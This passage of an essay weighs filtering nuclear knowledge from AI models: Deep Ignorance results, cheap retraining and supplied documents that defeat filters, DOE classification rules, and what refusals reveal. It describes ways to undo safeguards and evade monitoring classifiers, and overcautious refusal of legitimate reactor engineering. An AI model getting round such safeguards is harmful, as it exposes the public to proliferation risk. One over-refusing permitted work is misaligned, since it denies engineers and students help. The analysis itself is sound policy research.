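A model can still use a fact that was filtered out of its training data if a user supplies it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject, largely prevented models from using the abstracts. But none of the safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied documents.

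The same researchers point out that if a model can search for dangerous information, its user can too, so the model may add little. This argument is good when a single page contains the answer, but weaker when the useful facts are scattered, because the model can save its user the work of compiling them. Still, search alone does not make a model an expert, as the experiment with the reactor operator examination showed.

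Rathi and Radford warn that the trend toward more effective filtering could reverse if large models learn a subject from the few samples that filters miss, or from a few examples found by search. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information from very noisy data. They studied filters that remove low-quality text, not dangerous text, but their result is a reason to take seriously the small amounts of dangerous text that filters miss.

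A capable model can also reason from science that nobody proposes to remove. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment started with a general education in physics, and a model needs much of the same knowledge to help students with coursework. The filtering experiments barely address such reasoning. The largest model among them with a published size had 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers did not try to match the best models of that size. The finding that filtering improves with scale is based on subject knowledge in small models, so we can't infer from it what a leading model could derive from the physics it kept.

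### Rare facts, common facts and unstated conclusions

The evidence for filtering is strongest when a fact is rare and appears in only a few documents. Models learn rare facts weakly anyway, and removing a few documents has little downside. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to predict that family's proteins well, and that data from other families did not readily make up for the loss. This supports removing a narrow body of data, though proteins are an imperfect guide to engineering facts.

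The filter still has to find the right documents. Rathi and Radford note that a classifier selects text about a subject, which is not always the text that most improves a model's ability in it. A rare fact may also remain easy to find online, where a model with search can recover it.

**A fact repeated everywhere.** The arithmetic is much less favorable for common facts. If n documents contain a fact and the filter catches a share q of them, the number left is:

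n × (1 − q)

A filter that catches 95 percent of the relevant documents would miss one if there were 20, but 1,000 if there were 20,000. Many of those it missed would restate the same information in different words, and a model can learn as well from a restatement as from the original. Some of the missed information would be in short passages of documents on another subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

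Filtering more aggressively would catch more, but it would also remove more of the surrounding subject. The medical experiments show that filtering can suppress a whole field, at least in small models, but not that it can remove one widely known fact and keep the rest of the field. Developers would have little reason to filter out general reactor engineering, which governments publish on purpose.

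Filtering has the least support for keeping out a conclusion that no document states, because there is no document to remove. The developer would have to remove enough supporting facts to block every way of inferring the conclusion, including ways nobody has noticed. *Connecting the Dots* and the unlearning studies show that models can draw simple conclusions of this kind. It is unclear how far current models can do so with difficult engineering, and a developer should not take the lack of a published demonstration as evidence that they can't.

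### Whether partial ignorance is worth having

An imperfect filter can still be useful, because restoring the missing knowledge takes suitable text, computing power and some skill in training models. The computing is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost less than $100 if the attacker already has the right data. Collecting that data may cost far more. According to *Deep Ignorance*, the biology documents it used came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

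That reply is more convincing for specialized material than for common knowledge, since anyone can collect ordinary textbooks. It is also somewhat convincing for scattered information, because an attacker who must first find and assemble the pieces has already done much of the work the model would have saved.

Lower reliability may matter as much as higher cost. Suppose a task depends on ten facts, and a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the model will get all ten right about 90 percent of the time. If filtering lowers its accuracy on each fact to 90 percent, it will get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. The numbers are illustrative, but a moderate loss of accuracy on each fact can make a long task much more likely to fail.

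The errors may also be hard to notice. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and others gave fluent answers that were completely false. A patient might miss mistakes that a doctor would see at once. Filtering is therefore likely to hinder novices more than trained teams, who can spot errors and look up the missing information.

Rathi and Radford add that a model with gaps in its knowledge would have to reason longer about the missing subject, which would give a monitoring classifier more text to examine. This helps only if the developer runs the model and the model writes its reasoning down. The developer of an open-weight model can't count on either condition, so it has to rely mostly on the cost and unreliability that filtering creates. If the filter removes too much reactor engineering, students and plant operators will also get unreliable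 answers.

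## Would the nuclear rules make a good rulebook for a filter?

A developer that filters training documents or a model's answers has to define what to remove or block. It could write its own definition or borrow headings that governments have already published. The two available sets are the presumptions in the Department of Energy's classification rule and the equipment headings in the trigger lists that nuclear exporters share.

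### What the headings would allow and withhold

The trigger lists cover reactors, some of the materials used in them, and plants that enrich uranium, make fuel, reprocess used fuel or produce heavy water. The table compares the lists with the presumptions on eight subjects.

| Subject | Classification presumptions | Trigger lists | What a filter would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic physics, chemistry and engineering | Open | No heading | Allow |
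| General effects of nuclear weapons | Open | No heading | Allow |
| Civilian power reactors | Open | Main equipment listed | Depends on the list |
| Reprocessing of used fuel | Open, apart from classified production rates and inventories | Plants and equipment listed | Depends on the list |
| General theory of enrichment | Open | Plants and equipment listed | Depends on the list |
| Details of critical steps in enrichment | Restricted Data | Plants and equipment listed | Withhold |
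| Detailed weapon designs | Restricted Data | No heading | Withhold only under the presumptions |
| Fusion driven by lasers | No presumption | No heading | Undecided |

The trigger lists make a poor filter because their drafters wrote headings such as "reactor vessel" to set conditions on sales, not to forbid topics. If a developer kept the lists' exclusion for public-domain information, the filter would remove almost nothing from a collection of public web pages. Without the exclusion, the filter would block questions that plant operators ask every day. The lists might be more useful for recognizing an attempted purchase, such as a user who wants help buying a listed component while hiding its destination.

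The presumptions fit better because they concern information. They would let a model discuss uranium ores, the ordinary chemical properties of plutonium and the kinds of waste that weapons plants produce. A filter that looked only for words such as "plutonium" or "warhead" would block much of this, along with a school essay on Hiroshima.

The presumptions cover some information that has little to do with the spread of weapons. One heading covers where American weapons are deployed and how they perform, and another covers their vulnerability to sabotage. Neither would help a country much to build its first bomb. A company might still keep its model from discussing these subjects, but mainly to protect the American arsenal, an aim that a developer in another country might not share.

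The presumptions also leave gaps, because under the Code of Federal Regulations they apply to "certain but not all nuclear-related areas". Fusion that confines hot gas with magnets is presumed open, but the lists do not mention fusion that compresses fuel with lasers. Some of the wording is also unclear. The heading on weapons covers "detailed designs, specifications, and functional descriptions". If "detailed" applies only to the designs, a filter would have to withhold an encyclopedia's account of how a bomb works.

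Under another heading, the rules allow the release of information "solely" about health and safety. A question about protecting workers in an enrichment plant may not qualify, because a good answer could involve the enrichment process. A filter has to decide such a case in seconds, while the Director of the Office of Classification can take weeks.

### What a developer could copy

The default toward openness is the part of the nuclear rules most worth borrowing. Basic science and civilian reactor information is open, and significant doubt about whether something should be secret counts against secrecy. A filter with the same default would answer a question about reactor cooling without requiring a reason. Companies may lean toward refusing, since one dangerous answer would attract far more attention than many refusals to students.

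A developer could also adapt the rule's public-benefit criterion by recording who is worse off when it withholds information on a subject. If it adopted the ban on using secrecy to avoid embarrassment, it could not refuse a harmless nuclear question just because the answer might attract bad publicity.

Officials grade secrets by how much damage disclosure could do, from "undue risk" for Confidential information to "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A filter could also grade questions. For example, it might answer some but log them for review, answer others only for users the company has checked, and refuse to answer a small number for anyone.

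The Department reviews its guides every five years, which is better than not reviewing them, but a developer may release several generations of models in that time. Reviewing a filter with each major model would make more sense, because a more capable model may make an old limit inadequate, and new evidence may show that another was unnecessary.

People with access to classified nuclear information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge a classification they think is wrong. Their agency must give an initial response within 60 days and may not retaliate. Challengers who are dissatisfied with the response, or still have none after 180 days, can appeal to the Director of the Office of Classification, and then to the official who decides on declassification. The rule sets no deadline for answering proposals from the public.

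A chatbot user who gets a refusal is in much the same position as the public under nuclear secrecy law. But the user knows what question was refused, which makes a useful appeal possible. A developer could let a nuclear engineer submit the question to a reviewer with technical training, and could publish how often such appeals succeed.

### Missing guides and revealing refusals

Without the unpublished guides, a developer that copied the headings would have to guess which details of a production process to block. A cautious guess would block textbook material, while a permissive one might let through something officials consider secret, and the developer would have no reliable way to tell which mistake it had made.

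Giving the company the guides would create another problem. If a filter refused only classified statements and answered everything else, each refusal would confirm a secret. Suppose someone has a list of possible statements about a classified subject, and each has a probability p of being the secret. The filter refuses every secret statement and also a share b of the harmless ones. After a refusal, the probability that the statement is secret is:

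P(secret | refusal) = p / (p + b × (1 − p))

Suppose a statement has a 10 percent chance of being secret, and the filter refuses every secret statement. If the filter never refuses a harmless statement, a refusal raises that probability to 100 percent. If it refuses half of the harmless statements, a refusal raises the probability only to about 18 percent. If it refuses all of them, the probability stays at 10 percent. A filter can therefore hide the exact boundary of a secret only by also withholding harmless information.

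Government agencies have a similar difficulty with requests for records, and sometimes answer that they can neither confirm nor deny that a record exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used in a secret attempt to recover a Soviet submarine. The response works only if the agency also gives it when it has nothing to hide. The Department of Energy does not track its Glomar responses, according to its *DOE Chief FOIA Officer Report 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge how consistently it does this. The Department's "no comment" rule for cleared staff rests on the same reasoning.

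A company that has only the published headings reveals much less, because its refusals reflect its own guesses. The danger grows as the filter matches the real guides more closely. The government therefore has good reason not to help a public chatbot match them exactly, even if the company could keep the guides themselves secure.

### Judging a conversation instead of a fact

Axios notes that AI companies can struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb. A filter based on subject categories would not help them, because it would treat a student, a journalist and a buyer for a secret weapons program identically if they all asked the same general question about enrichment.

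The NNSA's risk indicators are meant for this problem. A classifier that uses them could allow a policy discussion of weapons but flag a series of questions about openly published engineering. A category filter would allow all of those questions because each falls under an open heading. The classifier also has some chance of detecting when harmless facts become sensitive in combination, because it processes the whole conversation.

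Indicators also have weaknesses. People can lie about their purpose, and a classifier cannot detect what a user has already learned elsewhere. The company also has to examine private conversations. Users who are refused cannot look up the reason because the indicators are unpublished, whereas anyone can read a list of headings and argue that an entry is too broad.

A developer also cannot use indicators to filter training data, because a web page has no user whose intentions it could judge. It cannot rely on them for an open-weight model either. In both cases the developer has to choose what to restrict by subject, and the presumptions are a better guide than the trigger lists. For a model on the company's own servers, the indicators can take account of purpose and combination, which the headings cannot.

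### How the government screens its own documents

Rules about information have no effect until someone applies them to documents. The National Research Council's *Declassifying Documents* (1995) argued that narrowing what counts as classified would not make the Department of Energy more open unless the Department also found a way to review its files. An AI developer would also have to review documents, but in a far larger collection and without the Department's classification guides.

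Many ordinary national security records become eligible for automatic declassification at a certain age, but Restricted Data do not, so someone has to make sure that none are mixed in. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*, agencies must review those older records page by page unless they have determined that a record is "highly unlikely" to contain any. The requirement took effect in October 1998. The government's plan for carrying it out must specify how much agencies will use automated tools.

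Human review is an imperfect standard too. The law requires the Secretary of Energy to report to Congress every two years on any Restricted Data released by mistake. Under an earlier version of this system, the Department had enough mistaken releases to report that it reached its *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, which the public can read only with deletions.

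There seems to be no published figure for how accurately any program finds Restricted Data. The closest evidence comes from *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016), which examined nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. Its algorithms identified 90 percent of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11 percent of the others.

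Those rates could help an archivist decide what to read first, but they would not be good enough for screening nuclear secrets. If 100 pages in a collection of 10,000 contained Restricted Data, a program with a 90 percent detection rate and an 11 percent false-positive rate would miss 10 of them and flag 1,089 harmless pages.

The State Department later reported a better result from a pilot program, which was 97 percent accurate in deciding whether to declassify cables from 1997, according to an official quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot*. Staff took part throughout the review. The department had trained the program on its own past decisions, so "accurate" mostly means that the program agreed with earlier reviewers, who may have been wrong. Souza and colleagues raise this concern about their own data and call for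 research on how consistently officials classify the same material.

The nuclear side of the government appears to have automated less. In a review of its classification guidance, the Department of Energy (2022) said it did not use an electronic tool to mark classified information according to its guides. The Information Security Oversight Office (2026), which oversees classification across the government, issued a notice on using AI with classified information and told agencies to update their policies. Neither document shows that a program can reliably replace a trained reviewer.

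Developers could not review their training data by hand. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, small by commercial standards, trained on 550 billion tokens. At roughly 500 tokens to a page, that is about 1.1 billion pages. A reviewer who read one page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 9,000 years to finish.

A developer would have to let software make most of the decisions, as those researchers did. Their word list cleared most documents without further review, much as the law's "highly unlikely" exception does.

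### What a filter would cost nuclear engineers

Nuclear engineers already use general AI models for work that a broad filter could block. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in May 2025. Fourteen teams tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in fission and fusion research. The models were good at summarizing literature and planning projects but poor at detailed technical work, such as writing usable input files for reactor simulations.

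Restrictions already affected two of the teams. One was planning corrosion experiments for advanced reactors and avoided export-controlled and other sensitive topics. It asked about an open-source program for simulating neutrons and assumed that answers about controlled alternatives would have been worse, because less had been published about them. The other team, which was studying how to raise the output of an existing power reactor, asked ChatGPT to prepare inputs for export-controlled software. The results were unusable even after the team supplied manuals and examples.

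Both teams blamed a shortage of public data, and neither mentioned a model refusing to help. The workshop is therefore evidence about what users lose when technical information is kept out of a model, more than about what they lose when a classifier is added. Current models are much more capable than those of May 2025 and might handle some of these tasks, but they would still have trouble with software whose documentation they had never seen.

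A filter based on the presumptions would probably have allowed nearly all of the workshop's projects. One based on the trigger lists' reactor heading could have blocked several of the eight fission projects, including the one on raising a reactor's output. Even a narrower filter that looked for isotope separation might have flagged work unrelated to weapons. One fusion team studied changing the mix of isotopes in structural materials so that they would become less radioactive, and another team ranked medical isotopes. The filter could easily have misclassified either project as related to enrichment.

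Anthropic acknowledges that an overly cautious system might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework. It could also refuse people who work on preventing proliferation. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, a webinar scheduled for October 2026, was to cover using AI to analyze proliferation risks and to build safeguards into new reactor designs. People doing this work need to discuss how someone might misuse a plant, and a filter would flag that discussion as suspicious.

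Users who are refused an answer may switch to another model. On *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a test of nuclear engineering knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best on true-or-false questions, at about 80 percent, but gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, had the highest overall accuracy. A company that withheld ordinary reactor engineering from its own service would inconvenience its customers without making the knowledge much harder to get.

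### AI in reactor licensing

Companies also want to use AI to prepare the long documents that regulators require before anyone can build or run a reactor. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, strongly oppose this. They argue that licensing exists to make the people responsible for a plant understand its risks, and that writing the documents helps them do so. A fluent draft could contain a small error that reviewers overlook because they tend to trust a computer's output. Guerra and Khlaaf also think that checking the draft properly might take longer than writing it.

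Their point about understanding would hold even if models made very few mistakes. The evidence on speed is weaker, since it comes partly from a study in which experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools took 19 percent longer. Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) was more favorable, judging AI-assisted drafting of reactor safety documents feasible and valuable while acknowledging that technical precision and traceability needed work. But the laboratory was evaluating its own project, so this does not settle the matter either.

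The objection about secrecy matters most for a filter. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that a model needs project-specific data to be useful in licensing, so a nuclear company may have to hand sensitive information to an AI company. If the AI company trained a model on that information, someone might later extract it. A filter on public training data would not prevent this, because the sensitive material would come from the customer. The relevant protections would be contracts, secure servers and a ban on training with customers' documents.

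A filter that removed too much reactor engineering could also make the safety problem worse, because the model would make more errors when writing licensing text. Anyone who shares Guerra and Khlaaf's concern about subtle errors has reason to want general models either to know reactor safety well or to openly decline to write such text.

### Szilard on compartmentalization

Leo Szilard, who had campaigned to keep fission research from Germany, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that secrecy had also slowed the American bomb program. He blamed compartmentalization, the practice of giving each worker only the information needed for their task. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* quotes him at length.

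Szilard said that compartmentalization had kept American scientists from realizing that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. He thought they should have known this in the fall of 1940. British scientists, who could share their findings, worked it out and told the American government in the middle of 1941. Szilard thought that without the delay, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

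That last claim is Szilard's guess. He was not a neutral witness, and enormous plants would still have had to be built even if the insight had come earlier. His claim that the possibility was recognized late is more believable, because he could point to another group that had combined the same kind of information sooner. He also testified that scientists eventually broke the rules on purpose, since "we would rather violate rules than slow down our work".

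Another witness, the chemist Harold Urey, said that staff at an enrichment plant in Oak Ridge learned about the risk of an accidental chain reaction only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. But according to a later account, the staff already knew of the risk and had designed their equipment to avoid it, and measurements later showed that the original design was safe.

Before the Army took over, a civilian research committee introduced compartmentalization to convince the armed services that scientists could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later thought that such rigid rules had been unnecessary, but that they had probably made the services more willing to share information.

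A filter would usually hinder people less than the wartime rules did, because an engineer can still look up published facts that a model withholds, whereas a Manhattan Project scientist could not find a missing result in a library. A filter would be most like the wartime rules when someone needs to connect information from several fields, which is one of the main reasons to use a model. An engineer may not know that a relevant fact exists, and so may never look for it.

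### Access for vetted users

Part of the wartime program's problem was that people with a legitimate need for information could not get it. The access permits that the Atomic Energy Commission introduced in 1955 addressed a similar problem for civilian companies. However, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Categories of available information*, permit holders may not receive Top Secret information or anything on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons.

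A developer could copy that structure. Everyone would get answers about basic science and ordinary reactor engineering. Engineers whose employers had confirmed their identity and work could get more detailed help with sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. Weapon design would stay off limits even for these engineers, since a reactor company has no need for it.

The precedent does not authorize an AI company to share Restricted Data. The government issues the permits and controls the secret information, which an ordinary commercial model should not contain. A vetted service would therefore have to be limited to unclassified material, and Part 810 might still require permission before a foreign engineer could use it. For controlled software, the Oak Ridge team that had failed to get working inputs suggested training specialized models securely. That would keep the data and the users inside an organization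 that already had permission to handle the data.

Vetting also fails sometimes. Abdul Qadeer Khan had legitimate access to centrifuge designs through his employer when he copied them. A developer would need to keep logs, watch for stolen accounts and withdraw access when someone changed jobs. Nuclear power stations could make part of this easier, because they already vet staff who enter without an escort.

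Students and independent researchers would find it harder to qualify. A university could vouch for an engineering student, but a teenager curious about reactors or a journalist investigating an enrichment company may have nobody to vouch for them. They would lose little if the vetted service covered only a few sensitive processes, but if it covered all of reactor engineering, they would need a sponsor to ask about textbook material.
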